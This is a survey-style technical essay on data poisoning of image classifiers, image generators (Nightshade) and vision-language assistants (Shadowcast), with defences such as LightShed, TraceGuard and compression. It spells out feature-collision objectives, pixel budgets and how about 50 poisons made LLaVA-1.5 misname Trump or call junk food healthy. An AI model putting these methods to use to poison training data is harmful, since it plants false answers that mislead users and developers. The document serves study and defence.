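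With new classes chosen at random, the network classified 63.3% of ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures correctly. On a version of ImageNet with nine broad classes, the figure was 87.9%. Networks trained on the original pictures and labels scored 95.3% on CIFAR-10 and 96.6% on the ImageNet version.

Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, suggested that the alterations might also contain faint traces of visible features from the new class. Goh estimated that these traces accounted for at least 23.5 percentage points of the 88% accuracy in the random version, so this experiment does not perfectly isolate non-robust features.

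A second version of the experiment is harder to explain this way. It gave every picture the label of the next class, so every bird was labeled a cat and every cat a deer. The visible content therefore consistently matched the wrong label, and a network that learned only from it would call an ordinary cat a deer and score close to zero. But the trained network gave the true label for 43.7% of ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures and the shifted label for only 16.2%. On the nine-class ImageNet, true-label accuracy was 64.4%.

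Ilyas and colleagues also repeated the procedure with a robust network, made by adversarial training, as the first classifier. This time, small changes could not add strongly predictive patterns to the pictures, and the results reversed. The new network gave the shifted label for 65.5% of ordinary pictures and the true label for 5.8%. The earlier result therefore depended on what the alterations contained, not only on the relabelling.

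### Keeping only the robust features

In a companion experiment, the researchers tried to remove non-robust features from the training data. For each training picture, they altered the pixels of an unrelated picture until a robust network gave it nearly the same features as the training picture. They then gave the altered picture the training picture's label.

This is the feature-matching step of a collision attack, without any limit on how much the picture can change. With the robust network, matching the features required visible changes, and the altered pictures resembled the targets. Ilyas and colleagues then did the same with a standard network, and those pictures still mostly resembled their starting pictures. They trained new networks on each set with ordinary training.

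The attack sizes in this table are the square root of the sum of squared changes, so 0.5 is the same size as in the relabelling experiment.

| How the network was made | Accuracy, unaltered pictures | Under attack of size 0.25 | Under attack of size 0.5 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Ordinary training, original pictures | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0% |
| Adversarial training, original pictures | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
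| Ordinary training, pictures matched in robust network | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Ordinary training, pictures matched in standard network | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0% |

The last row is the most relevant to poisoning. Its training pictures were in effect feature collisions with the target's label attached, and a new network trained on them recognised ordinary pictures almost as well as one trained on the originals. Colliding with the target had added information to each picture that people could not see but that helped the network recognise the target's class.

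Later tests cast doubt on the third row's suggestion that cleaning the data might be enough to produce a robust network. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with a pixel budget of 8. The adversarially trained network classified 61.6% of attacked pictures correctly, but the network trained on its "robust" pictures classified only 2.0% correctly. They found that non-robust features had reappeared in the second network, since a robust feature can be built out of non-robust ones. A defender who wants an encoder to ignore non-robust features therefore has to change how the encoder is trained, not just filter the pictures.

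### Putting the correct label back

In the relabelling experiment, a dog picture with cat patterns is labelled "cat", and the network learns to recognise cats. If the label stays "dog", the network should learn to call cats dogs. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, pointed out that keeping the original labels turns the experiment into a clean-label poisoning attack. An attacker who slightly altered every CIFAR-10 training picture in this way could make the classifier give a chosen wrong label 43.7% of the time.

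This may explain why collision poisons work. The altered photograph of the low-fuel light would contain patterns that the encoder uses to recognise check-engine lights but people do not. Real photographs of check-engine lights contain the same patterns, so the trained model applies the caption to them too.

In *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons* (2021), Fowl, Chiang and colleagues carried out the attack that Nakkiran had described. They wanted to ruin a classifier's general accuracy, partly so that companies could publish users' photographs in a form useless for training. They used a network already trained on clean data to alter every picture in the CIFAR-10 training set by up to 8 steps, and kept the correct labels. A new ResNet-18 trained on the altered pictures classified 6.25% of ordinary test pictures correctly, compared with 94.56% after clean training. Random noise of the same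 size reduced accuracy only to 90.52%.

The new network learned the poisoned training pictures, classifying 99.99% of them correctly, but it classified only 6.16% of the same pictures correctly without the alterations. When Fowl and colleagues pushed all the dogs towards "cat", the network later labelled ordinary cats as dogs. Replacing each label with the class that the alteration imitated raised accuracy from 6.25% to 75.69%, as the non-robust-features account predicts.

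Fowl and colleagues could not reach comparable accuracy on CIFAR-10 when they replaced the altered pictures with photographs of house numbers labelled by the first network. This is evidence against the explanation that the altered pictures merely revealed where that network drew its boundaries between classes, because any pictures it labelled might then work equally well.

The attack also worked on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, provided that it pushed the images in each class towards one fixed other class. A budget of 8 steps reduced accuracy from 66.56% to 1.45%, and a budget of 4 reduced it to 3.57%. Without fixed pairs, the 8-step attack reduced accuracy only to 36.63%, perhaps because the alterations pushed images into relatively few classes.

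However, Fowl and colleagues had poisoned the entire training set. When 80% of the CIFAR-10 pictures were clean, accuracy was 93.65%, almost the same as the 93.90% from training on the clean pictures alone. With 10% clean data, accuracy was still 85.34%. The network learns the right label for cat patterns from clean pictures of cats. Training can also correct a poison's features when every layer is trainable, as happened with the single poison frog.

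A face-recognition test suggests that the share of poisoned images within a class matters more than their share of the whole dataset. Fowl and colleagues altered only the photographs of the people they wanted to protect, and recognition of those people fell from 86% to 8%. Other people's photographs were clean, but the network could not learn from them what the protected people looked like. An attacker who wants to change how a VLM handles one narrow concept may likewise benefit if the training set contains few clean examples of it.

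Adversarial training restored accuracy on poisoned CIFAR-10 to 83.01%, while accuracy was only 11.94% when the images were blurred instead. But adversarial training takes a lot of compute and can greatly reduce accuracy on harder datasets.

### Are these features or bugs?

Nakkiran accepted the relabelling result but showed that it does not hold for all adversarial examples. He designed alterations that made one classifier give the wrong answer while ten similar classifiers, trained from different random starting weights, still gave the right one. With a pixel budget of 8, the alterations fooled the attacked classifier 98.6% of the time but made a newly trained one give the same wrong answer only 0.8% of the time. Ordinary projected gradient descent fooled the new classifier 52.1% of the time.

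He then repeated the experiment in which each class receives the next class's label. A network trained on images with his special alterations gave the true label for 2.5% of ordinary pictures and the shifted label for 75.9%. The alterations, which Nakkiran called bugs, had exploited quirks of one set of weights and contained nothing another network could learn.

Ilyas and colleagues replied that their argument needed only some adversarial examples to come from useful features, because fixing every bug would still leave those. They had never claimed that all of them do. They also saw Nakkiran's result as support for their view. In their own tests, the original alterations most often fooled the types of network that learned best from the relabelled pictures. Nakkiran's alterations fit this trend, since they did not fool other networks and those networks learned nothing from them.

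Nakkiran also objected to the definition of a non-robust feature. He argued that for every robust feature, one can invent a non-robust one that gives the same values on all real images, so the definition reveals little about the data. Ilyas and colleagues conceded that their definition is looser than the idea they had in mind, and relied on the experiments to show that the patterns exist. This seems right to me, because although the definition is weak, an invented feature of that kind would not have taught a new network to recognise cats.

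Whether an ordinary attack exploits a bug or a non-robust feature depends largely on the pixel budget. Crawford and colleagues compared how four retrained copies of a network responded to each picture before and after it was altered. They counted an alteration as a bug if it hardly moved the copies' answers. Among successful attacks with a budget of 3 steps, 39.6% moved the copies' answers by less than a tenth of the normal gap between the two classes. At 8 steps, only 0.2% did. The method assumes that retrained copies rely on the same features, which is plausible for the small classifiers in the test but may not hold elsewhere.

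The difference matters in practice because training pipelines often crop, flip and recolour pictures at random. In a test with a budget of 16 steps, ordinary attacks still worked after such changes 95.1% of the time, compared with only 3.9% for alterations made by Nakkiran's method.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) raised a different objection in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*. The relabelling experiment used one classifier to make the pictures and trained another on them, so the patterns might be useful only for that kind of training. Li and colleagues extracted non-robust features from a classifier and used the resulting pictures to train encoders in three other ways: contrastive training, which gives similar features to two altered versions of the same picture; masked-image training, which fills in hidden patches; and diffusion training, which removes noise.

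On CIFAR-10, the contrastive encoder trained on non-robust pictures reached 43.3% of the accuracy it had when trained on natural pictures, compared with 79.1% for robust pictures. The lowest figure for non-robust pictures across the four kinds of training was 30.7%. Adversarial examples transferred well between classifiers of different designs but poorly between kinds of training, even with the same network design. Li and colleagues concluded that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one way of learning.

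That is good evidence that these patterns are not general knowledge about cats and dogs, but it does not undermine the account of poisoning, because a poison only needs to work on the kind of encoder the victim uses. *Natural Jammers* (2026) adds that non-robust features can mislead standard networks even on unaltered photographs, so a pattern that helps on average may still cause errors on particular pictures.

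### From classifiers to vision-language models

The relabelling and poisoning experiments all used image classifiers, which learn from a fixed list of labels. CLIP learns to match pictures with captions, so applying the results to it is an inference. The main argument still applies, because CLIP's training also rewards any pattern that helps with the match, whether or not people can see it. But the contrastive training that Li and colleagues tested used no captions, so their results are only a rough guide to which patterns CLIP uses.

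Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) offer more direct evidence on CLIP, and a geometric explanation, in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*. They started from random noise and adjusted it until CLIP matched it to a phrase such as "a photo of a bedroom" about twice as strongly as it matches a typical photograph to a simple description. By repeating this many times, they estimated that such images vary in more than 135,000 independent directions, out of a maximum of 150,528, the number of colour values in each image. Real photographs of one kind of scene varied in only about 20. A meaningless string of letters gave much the same result as the real phrases.

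If the images that CLIP accepts as bedrooms fill almost the whole space of possible images, some of them should lie close to any given photograph. Salvatore and colleagues tested 18 classifiers and found that those whose accepted images spread in fewer directions were harder to attack, as this explanation predicts. But their CLIP images began as noise, with no limit on how far each pixel could change, so the experiment does not show that a bedroom match lies within 8 steps of a particular photograph. The geometry also does not explain the relabelling result, because closeness alone would not teach a new network to recognise ordinary cats. The geometric and non-robust features accounts may well describe different aspects of the same weakness.

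For an attack on a known, frozen encoder, it hardly matters whether the alteration uses a pattern common to all check-engine photographs or a quirk in that encoder's weights. It matters more when the attacker has to guess the encoder, because a common pattern may still work on a different encoder, particularly one trained in a similar way, while a quirk probably will not.

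## Nightshade: feature matching in captioned images for image generators

An image generator makes pictures from words, so a poisoner has to change what it draws for a word, rather than the label it gives a picture, as in the attacks on classifiers. Shan, Ding and colleagues (2023) did this with feature matching in *Nightshade*. The attacker takes a photograph of a dog with a truthful caption that mentions the dog, and alters the pixels until its features nearly match those of a cat photograph. A generator trained on enough of these pairs draws cats when asked for a dog.

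This works because generators such as Stable Diffusion, an open model, learn from compressed versions of images. An image encoder turns each training picture into a small grid of numbers. Training adds noise to those numbers and teaches the generator to remove it, using the caption as a guide. When someone types a prompt, the generator starts from pure noise, removes it step by step, and passes the result to a decoder that turns it into pixels. If a picture captioned "dog" has the numbers of a cat picture, the generator learns to produce cat numbers for the word "dog", and the decoder turns them into a picture of a cat. The features are therefore the output that the generator learns to produce, whereas a vision-language model takes them as input.

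### Few pictures per word

Earlier poisoning research suggested that an attacker might need to control close to 20% of the training set, which is impractical against a generator trained on hundreds of millions of images. Shan and colleagues pointed out that a typical concept has only thousands of training images, and an attacker targeting one word has to compete only with those, much as in Fowl and colleagues' face-recognition test.

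### Building a poison

The attacker first chooses captions that state the concept clearly, because a caption such as "a photo of a dog" concentrates the effect of training on one word, while one about a beach with kites, children and a dog spreads it over several. Shan and colleagues used the generator's text encoder to score captions by how close their features were to those of the concept word, and kept the image-caption pairs whose captions scored high.

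The next step is to get target images, which the paper calls anchors. Shan and colleagues used an existing generator to make them, prompting it for "a photo of" the target concept, in this case a cat. This gives typical, uncluttered pictures, and poisons aimed at them reinforce one another. Poisons aimed at real photographs would change the model in somewhat different ways, because real photographs vary in lighting, pose and background.

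Finally, the attacker matches the features. With b for the base image, t for the target and x for the poison, the problem is roughly

minimise ‖F(x) − F(t)‖² + α · max(LPIPS(x, b) − p, 0)

where F is the generator's image encoder and α sets how heavily the second term counts. The limit p on LPIPS, the network-based score that is lower for more similar images, was 0.07. If the poison scores 0.05, the second term is zero and the optimiser can concentrate on the features. If it scores 0.10, the attacker pays a penalty of 0.03α. The penalty in "Poison Frogs", by contrast, pulled on every change, however small.

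### What the perceptual limit buys

A pixel budget sets the same limit for every part of a picture. A budget of 8 allows eight steps of speckle on a plain wall, where it may be easy to see, but forbids twenty steps in a dog's fur, where it may disappear among the hairs. An LPIPS limit does not cap the change to individual colour values. The attacker can make large changes where they add little to the LPIPS score, and so has more freedom to match the target's features for the same measured loss of quality.

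Unlike a pixel budget, an LPIPS limit does not guarantee a minimum PSNR. LPIPS also averages over the whole picture, so a small, ugly patch may barely affect the score. And because a neural network computes the score, an optimiser working against it may well find changes that are more noticeable to people than the score indicates.

How visible the changes are depends a lot on the artwork. Martin, Chan and Ma (2025), in *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models*, report that rich textures hide such changes better than flat shading. The University of Chicago's *Nightshade Software User Guide* warns that a higher intensity setting makes the poison stronger but generally also more visible.

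### About a hundred poisons

Shan and colleagues tested four generators. They trained one from scratch on about a million captioned pictures. They took the other three, Stable Diffusion 2, the larger Stable Diffusion XL and DeepFloyd, already trained by other organisations, and trained them further on 100,000 clean pairs plus the poisons. About 100 poisons were enough to corrupt one concept.

For the three existing models, the number of clean pictures in the extra training (100,000) matters as much as the number of poisons (100). If one caption in a thousand mentions dogs, the extra training includes about 100 clean dog pictures, so 100 poisons make up half of the pictures captioned as dogs. The result therefore applies most directly to developers who update a model on fresh data. It doesn't show that 100 poisons would have the same effect among the hundreds of millions of pictures used to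 train the model originally. Ben Zhao, who led the project with Heather Zheng, seems to have accepted this. According to AIPressRoom's *This new data poisoning tool lets artists fight back against generative AI*, a repost of a 2023 magazine article, he expected that attackers would need thousands of poisons to do real damage to larger models.

Plainly mismatched pairs, such as a cat picture captioned as a dog, needed several times as many examples as Nightshade, even though an unaltered cat picture has perfect cat features and a poison only approximates them. Nightshade's advantage probably came from choosing clear captions and typical targets, while the mismatched pairs used ordinary captions and photographs. An attacker who did not care about stealth could choose clear captions and typical targets for mismatched pairs too.

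The damage also spread to related words. Poisoning "dog" affected "puppy" and "wolf" because the generator represents these words similarly, so a user cannot reliably avoid the poison by choosing a synonym. When Shan and colleagues poisoned hundreds of concepts in one model, the model became worse at generating images of almost anything.

Later training can undo some of this kind of damage. Duan, Yao and colleagues (2025) found in *The Alignment Illusion* that clean preference training gradually weakened a false association planted during fine-tuning. They also used Nightshade as a comparison method.

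### Filters, and the viewers nobody asked

Shan and colleagues tested several filters a developer might use. One discards training pairs on which a clean model makes unusually large errors, since a poison is meant to contradict what the model has learned. It was ineffective, partly because many ordinary pictures also produce large errors. Another scores how well each picture fits its caption, and was much better at catching mismatched pairs than at catching Nightshade's. The scoring model presumably uses a different encoder from the one the attacker targeted, and Martin and colleagues say standard classifiers can still recognise Nightshade's pictures.

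The paper's evidence that people cannot see the perturbations is weaker than its claims of invisibility suggest. Its 185 participants judged images produced by poisoned generators, to establish whether the attack had worked. Nobody asked them to find poisoned images in a training set. The claim that a poisoned image with an LPIPS score of up to 0.07 passes for an ordinary one therefore rests on the score and the researchers' own visual inspection.

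### A price on scraping

Nightshade's creators meant it for artists. Many developers collect pictures from the web without permission, and an opt-out notice works only if the developer chooses to respect it. In *Fighting Back Against AI Piracy with Ben Zhao and Heather Zheng*, an episode of the University of Chicago podcast Big Brains, Zhao said the tool was meant to give copyright "a little bit of teeth". According to the project's statement, quoted in *New Nightshade Tool Makes Art Into Poison for Generative AI Image Engines* (2024), the goal is to add a small cost to every picture a developer takes without authorisation, rather than to break models, so that paying for a licence comes to look like the better deal.

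An artist who uses the tool picks one word for the main subject of a picture and puts it in the caption or the alt text, the description stored with an image on a web page. The tool then alters all pictures with that word towards the same wrong subject, for example all cars towards cows. The guide advises against announcing that a picture is poisoned, because a developer could then filter it out. This is a little awkward for a deterrent, since developers have to know that poisoned pictures exist without knowing which ones they are.

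DailyAI reported that some critics have likened Nightshade to a cyberattack on AI models. OpenAI described artists' use of Nightshade and Glaze, an earlier tool from the same group that disguises an artist's style, as "abuse" (80 Level, *OpenAI Describes Artists' Use of Glaze & Nightshade as "Abuse"*). The cyberattack comparison leaves out that developers can avoid the poison by not taking the pictures. It is more convincing when the tool harms a third party, such as someone who builds on an open model in good faith. Zhao conceded that people could use the technique maliciously, and nothing in the method restricts it to artists.

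Werdmuller (2023) made a more practical objection in *Meet Nightshade*. He supported the artists but thought they were entering an unwinnable arms race, in which each tool leads to a countermeasure and then to another tool. Outsiders cannot easily tell how much harm Nightshade has done because, as 80 Level points out, only the developers could say whether such tools affect their models.

### Poisoning your own photographs

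*DP2-VL* (Miao, Jia and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to protecting privacy. In the threat it addresses, someone collects another person's photographs from social media, adds captions with the person's name, relationships and belongings, and fine-tunes a VLM on them. Anyone can then show the model a new photograph of that person and ask who it is. The paper proposes that the owner alter the photographs before posting them, a protection partly inspired by Shadowcast and other attacks on VLMs.

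Unlike Nightshade, this method has no second picture to imitate. It takes the photograph's own features z, after the projector has converted them for the language model, and reverses the sign of every number:

target = −z / ‖z‖

Projected gradient descent then moves the altered photograph's features away from z and towards this opposite point, with a pixel budget of 8. Random blurring, noise, cropping and resizing during this process make the alteration harder to destroy by accident. The stranger's model learns to associate the name with the displaced features. A new, unaltered photograph of the same person has ordinary features, so the model does not connect it with the name.

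Miao and colleagues tested this on LLaVA-1.5. Their basic identity test used ten people, with about 25 images of each. The table gives the share of test cases in which the fine-tuned model identified the person correctly. The general prompts asked for a description, and the pointed ones asked directly about details such as the person's identity or job.

| Share of training photographs protected | General prompts | Pointed prompts |
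|---:|---:|---:|
| 0% | 94.00% | 95.21% |
| 20% | 84.62% | 89.14% |
| 40% | 83.59% | 85.14% |
| 60% | 58.57% | 75.96% |
| 80% | 50.69% | 66.49% |
| 100% | 2.14% | 7.19% |

Protecting all of a person's photographs nearly eliminates recognition, but when only four in five are protected, the model is still right about half the time. At this scale, the unprotected fifth is at most about five pictures. Most people who would want such a tool, or their friends, already have more than five unprotected photographs online.

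Cleaning the photographs before training also weakened the protection, though recognition on general prompts stayed far below 94%. It rose from 2.14% to 24.40% after strong JPEG compression and to 28.15% after DiffPure, which adds noise to a picture and then removes it with a diffusion model. The heavier of two blurs raised it to 32.40%, but Miao and colleagues noticed that the model then tended to repeat memorised details regardless of the picture it was given, so some of those answers may have been correct by chance.

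The method also worked on Qwen-VL and MiniGPT-v2, where recognition on general prompts was 3.12% and 5.24%. However, Miao and colleagues made a separate set of protected photographs for each model, so these tests do not show how well one set of alterations would protect against all the models. People who post photographs would need that broader protection because they do not know which model a stranger will use.

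### LightShed: seeing what people miss

By 2025, people had downloaded Glaze and Nightshade almost nine million times, according to the University of Cambridge. The tools' availability helped the researchers who defeated them, because anyone can use the tools to make as many pairs of clean and protected pictures as they like and train a network on the difference.

Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues (2025), in *LightShed*, did this. Their detector identified 99.98% of Nightshade's pictures and wrongly flagged none of the clean ones. Martin and colleagues describe how it works. One half of the network suppresses the picture's visible content and the other half reconstructs the alteration. LightShed then measures the reconstruction's entropy, which is roughly how much varied information it contains. If the entropy passes a threshold, LightShed flags the picture and subtracts the reconstructed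 alteration from it:

cleaned picture = protected picture − estimated alteration

Subtracting the perturbation lets a developer train on protected pictures instead of discarding them, so the artist loses even the benefit of having the work left out of the training set. Cambridge presented LightShed as a warning to artists and a call for better tools, and its creators share the code only on request, for research.

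Martin and colleagues ran LightShed on nine artworks, each in a clean version, a Glaze version, a Nightshade version and one with both. The alterations were faint but had a regular structure that followed the shapes and textures of the underlying picture, unlike random noise. Adding Glaze on top of Nightshade made the result easier to detect, disappointing artists who hoped two layers would be safer. Nine artworks is a small sample, but the results fit LightShed's near-perfect detection rate.

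A trained detector can easily spot a change that every human reviewer misses, which is encouraging for developers worried about malicious poisons. However, LightShed was trained on examples generated with a public tool, and a developer cannot generate examples this way if the attacker keeps the method private. Foerster and colleagues also found that a single detector could recognise several kinds of alteration, so it might catch a new method that resembles the known ones.

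Removal may not require examples. In *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need*, Pleimling, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) gave protected pictures to ordinary image-editing models with instructions such as "Denoise this image". This removed protections in eight case studies, which covered watermarks, deepfake prevention, tracing and defences against style imitation, but not concept poisoning like Nightshade's. On Mist, another tool against style imitation, people rated the results higher than LightShed's.

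Pleimling and colleagues tried to make two different protection schemes withstand their denoiser by including it in the process that alters the image. The denoiser still removed the protection easily. An artist can protect a picture only once, when posting it, but a developer can keep the file and try again with each better model.

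## Shadowcast: feature matching against vision-language assistants

Xu and colleagues' Shadowcast attack changes what a VLM writes about a picture, whereas Nightshade changes what a generator draws for a word.

Xu and colleagues tested two kinds of attack, with two tasks for each. In a Label Attack, the model names the wrong thing, much as a poisoned classifier would. In a Persuasion Attack, it writes a misleading account, which a classifier cannot do.

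| Kind of attack | Target: what the user's picture shows | Base: what the poison looks like | Test question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label | Donald Trump | Joe Biden | Who is this person? |
| Label | Check-engine light | Low-fuel light | What does this warning light mean? |
| Persuasion | Hamburger and fries | Healthy food | Is the food in the image healthy? |
| Persuasion | Children playing video games | Children being physically active | Is this activity good for physical health? |

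For each concept, Shadowcast gathered photographs through Google's image search and sorted them by hand. It used about 200 per concept to make poisons and kept another 200 of each target concept for testing. The success rates therefore measure how the model treats a whole concept, whereas most of the attacks on classifiers aimed at a single photograph.

The attacker in this scenario can add image-text pairs to the training set but has no control over the training itself.

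### Captions that are true and one-sided

A VLM learns from whole sentences, and Xu and colleagues wanted their sentences to match the image while emphasizing the base concept as strongly as possible.

Shadowcast made each text in two steps. LLaVA-1.5 first described the base image in detail, which kept the text close to what the picture shows. But such a description may never mention the concept the attacker cares about. For example, a description of a nutritious lunch can list the vegetables and the bread without calling any of it healthy, and a poison with that text would be weak. GPT-3.5-turbo therefore reworded the description to stress the concept.

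For the Label Attacks, the rewording only had to mention Joe Biden or the low-fuel light. For the junk-food task, it had to call the food healthy and explain why, and for the video-game task, it had to say the activity was good for children's physical health. One poison's text describes a bowl of avocados, tomatoes and courgettes on a wooden table and adds that these are good sources of fibre and vitamins. A reviewer comparing this text with the picture would find nothing wrong, but the explanation helps the attacker because the model may later repeat it about a hamburger.

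The image step uses the collision objective from the background section, with a pixel budget of 8. Xu and colleagues paired each base image with a randomly chosen target image and used projected gradient descent to move the base image's features toward the target's. Different low-fuel photographs therefore took on the features of different check-engine photographs, and together the poisons covered much of the feature range of real check-engine photographs. Each poison took an average of 86 seconds on one workstation graphics card, so 50 would take about 72 minutes, and computing time is not an obstacle.

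### Why a true caption can do the work of a false one

With a frozen encoder, one can show fairly precisely why this works. Let θ stand for the weights that training does change, mainly those of the language model. For an image x with question q and answer y, the training loss is

ℓ(θ; F(x), y) = −log p(y | F(x), q; θ)

which is small when the model already finds the answer probable. Each training step moves θ a little in the direction that reduces this loss. The image enters the formula only through its features, F(x).

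The poison image x looks like a low-fuel light and is paired with a true text y about low fuel. The same text would be false if paired with t, an unaltered photograph of a check-engine light. If F(x) = F(t), these two training examples have the same loss as a function of θ, so they have the same gradient and produce the same weight update. This holds at every training step because F never changes.

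A real match is never exact. If the gradient varies smoothly with the features, the gap between the two updates is limited by how close the match is:

‖∇ℓ(θ; F(x), y) − ∇ℓ(θ; F(t), y)‖ ≤ L · ‖F(x) − F(t)‖

Here ∇ is the gradient with respect to θ, and L is the fastest rate at which that gradient can change as the features change. In a large model, L may be big, and small gaps can add up over many steps, so a close match gives reason to expect good results but doesn't guarantee them.

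The toy case from the background section shows the size of the effect. There, the score for "low fuel" was a weighted sum of two features, with weights 1 and 0. Suppose that training minimises half the squared difference between this score and 1. Each update is then proportional to (1 − score) times the features:

| Example, captioned "low fuel" | Features | Score | Update to the two weights |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
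| Unaltered low-fuel light | (1, 0) | 1 | (0, 0) |
| Poison that looks like a low-fuel light | (0.05, 0.95) | 0.05 | (0.05, 0.90) |
| Check-engine light with a false caption | (0, 1) | 0 | (0, 1) |

The model learns nothing from the unaltered low-fuel photograph because it already gets it right. The poisoned version looks the same to a person but changes the weights almost as much as the obviously false example does.

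A human reviewer checks whether an image matches its text, and in a Shadowcast poison it does. The mismatch is between the text and the image's features, which reviewers don't look at. Duan and colleagues identify the frozen encoder as the weakness behind their own feature-collision attack too.

By the same argument, the attacker should not expect a poison to do much better than the falsely captioned photograph it stands in for.

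The argument also assumes that the victim uses the attacker's encoder, feeds it the same pixels and keeps its weights frozen. Most factors that weaken the attack in practice break one of these assumptions.

### What 50 pictures did

The main victim model was the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-1.5. Xu and colleagues fine-tuned it on 3,500 clean pairs of images and detailed descriptions, which other researchers had used to train MiniGPT-4, mixed with between 5 and 200 poisons. They froze the encoder and trained the language model with LoRA, which adds small trainable matrices to a model instead of changing all its weights. They made one pass through the data in batches of 128, or about 28 weight updates, so each poison was used once.

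With 30 poisons, the attack succeeded more than 60% of the time on both Label tasks. With 50, equal to 1.4% of the clean data, the model misidentified Trump as Biden in over 95% of test images and the check-engine light as a low-fuel light in over 80%. An answer counted as a success only if it named the base concept and did not name the target concept.

One probable reason so few poisons were enough is that a poison competes only with clean examples of the same concept, as Shan and colleagues argued for image generators. A general set of 3,500 descriptions is unlikely to include many of dashboards. LLaVA-1.5 had learned in earlier training what a check-engine light looks like, but little in the new data would have reinforced that.

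The attack left the model's general ability almost unchanged. Even with 200 poisons, the poisoned models scored about the same as the clean one on VizWiz, a set of questions that blind people asked about their own photographs, and on GQA, a set of questions about everyday scenes. A developer who relied on such benchmarks would not notice the attack, because they hardly test the concepts that the attacker changed. A direct test on warning lights would have exposed the problem at once, but the developer would have to think of running one.

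The attack also worked with all three phrasings of the question that Xu and colleagues tried for each task, none of which appeared in the training data. They also attacked a second model, MiniGPT-v2, using poisons made with its own encoder. With 50 poisons, the success rate was over 50% on all four tasks.

On the video-game task, LLaVA-1.5 trained only on clean data already described video games as good for physical health in about half the test images. Xu and colleagues reasonably take the result as a sign that the attack can push a model off a neutral position, but only the rise above that half is due to the poison. An 80% success rate would therefore be a much smaller effect here than on the engine-light task. Similarly, a rate just over 50% for MiniGPT-v2 would mean little here if its clean version answers in a similar way.

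### Answers about a different picture

In the published examples, when asked whether a hamburger and fries were healthy, the clean model answered no and mentioned calories, fat and salt. The poisoned model answered yes, on the grounds that the meal consisted of fresh vegetables including tomatoes, cucumbers and lettuce, and it listed broccoli in its answer about another burger.

This is what the equivalence argument predicts. Training had associated descriptions of salads with the features of burgers, so the model described a salad. The mismatch between the image and the description also limits how persuasive the attack can be, because someone looking at a burger will notice that there is no broccoli and will probably conclude that the model is broken. A blind user, or a program that acts on the model's answer without checking the image, would miss the mismatch.

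Some answers are more worrying. In one case, the poisoned model correctly identified video games in the picture, then produced an argument that they improve hand-eye coordination and reflexes. A parent might find this convincing because only the conclusion is wrong.

The Label tasks differ in a similar way. Nearly everyone can recognize Donald Trump in a photograph, but many drivers ask about a warning light because they do not know what it means. The engine-light attack succeeded less often but would probably do more harm.

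Xu and colleagues had eleven participants check the answers in the Persuasion tasks. The 18 surveys, of 30 answers each, covered the clean model and versions trained with 50 and 100 poisons. Participants judged whether each answer supported the base concept and rated its coherence and its relevance to the image from 1 to 5. The poisoned models' answers stayed coherent and mostly relevant. Relevance dropped slightly on the junk-food task, as one might expect when answers mention vegetables that aren't in the image. The participants agreed 99% of the time with GPT-3.5-turbo, which had scored the success of the Persuasion Attacks, so the automatic scoring seems sound.

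But nobody asked these participants, or anyone else, to find the poisoned images. The claim that Shadowcast's poisons escape human inspection is based on the pixel budget and on example pictures that the researchers judged nearly indistinguishable from the originals.

Guo, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *CBV*, disagree with the claim. Their examples of earlier methods, including a Shadowcast poison, have noticeable noise, especially in plain background areas. However, they gave all the earlier methods a perturbation limit of 0.1. This appears to be a fraction of the full colour range, which would let each value change by about 25 steps, three times what Xu and colleagues allowed. Their examples would then be evidence about a version of the attack with larger changes to the image than the original.

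### What software could look for

Xu and colleagues acknowledged that they tested no dedicated defence. They suggested adapting filtering and adversarial training from image classifiers, but expected difficulties with the amount of computation required, the different loss functions and a possible drop in performance.

The equivalence argument suggests that a filter could look for a mismatch between an example's image and its text. To an encoder like the attacker's, a poison's image resembles check-engine photographs, while its text resembles texts about fuel. *TraceGuard* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) uses this kind of mismatch to filter training data. For each training example, it finds the images with the most similar features and checks how similar their texts are to the example's own text. It then does the reverse, starting from similar texts and comparing their images. For the low-fuel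 poison, the nearest images would mostly be of engine lights, with texts about engines, so the poison would score badly in both directions.

The filter combines these scores with others, such as how often a phrase recurs in the dataset, and automatically determines how much data to remove. Across 19 attack set-ups, it removed an average of 98.4% of the poisons and 5.4% of the clean examples. These set-ups covered many kinds of poisoning and backdoor attack, so 98.4% is not a detection rate for Shadowcast.

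The filter discarded clean data when a dataset contained no poison, and some attacks designed with the filter in mind got past it. Like other automatic filters, it may also miss poisons designed for an encoder unlike its own.

### Other encoders, crops and compression

An attacker who does not have the victim's encoder must use a substitute. Xu and colleagues made poisons with the encoders of InstructBLIP and MiniGPT-v2, two other open VLMs, and tested the poisons on LLaVA-1.5. If G is the victim's encoder, the attack depends on the distance between G(x) and G(t), which the attacker never measured or optimized.

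The attack weakened but generally still worked. Success rose steadily with the number of poisons, except on the junk-food task when the substitute was MiniGPT-v2, so an attacker with the wrong encoder can often compensate by adding more poisoned images. Poisons made with LLaVA-1.5 and used against MiniGPT-v2 followed much the same pattern.

This is better for the attacker than the classifier benchmark would suggest, where attacks on small images rarely worked against an unknown network. The encoders of large VLMs may share more non-robust features because they learn from similar collections of captioned web images, and larger images give the attacker more colour values to change. Xu and colleagues attribute the result to the general tendency of adversarial changes to transfer between vision models, but they did not design their experiment to separate these explanations.

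Ordinary image processing breaks the assumption about identical pixels. Many developers randomly resize and crop training images, which shifts and rescales the poison so that the attacker's changes no longer line up with the encoder's grid of squares. In the classifier benchmark, random crops and flips roughly halved the success of the frog attack. Shadowcast held up better, remaining effective on all four tasks. It was more effective still when Xu and colleagues included the same random crops when making the poisons, so cropping probably does weaken poisons made without it.

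JPEG compression was more damaging to the attack. It discards fine detail that people rarely notice, and a faint pattern of pixel changes consists largely of such detail. When Xu and colleagues compressed every image before training, the attack remained effective on three of the four tasks. They then simulated JPEG compression while optimising new poisons, and the success rate rose in most cases.

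Compressing every image takes little compute and loses the developer little, but these results suggest that it will stop only some attacks, mostly by people who did not expect it. The attacker does not need to know exactly how the developer will process the images, since poisons made to survive many random crops will tend to survive a new one.

### Later reruns
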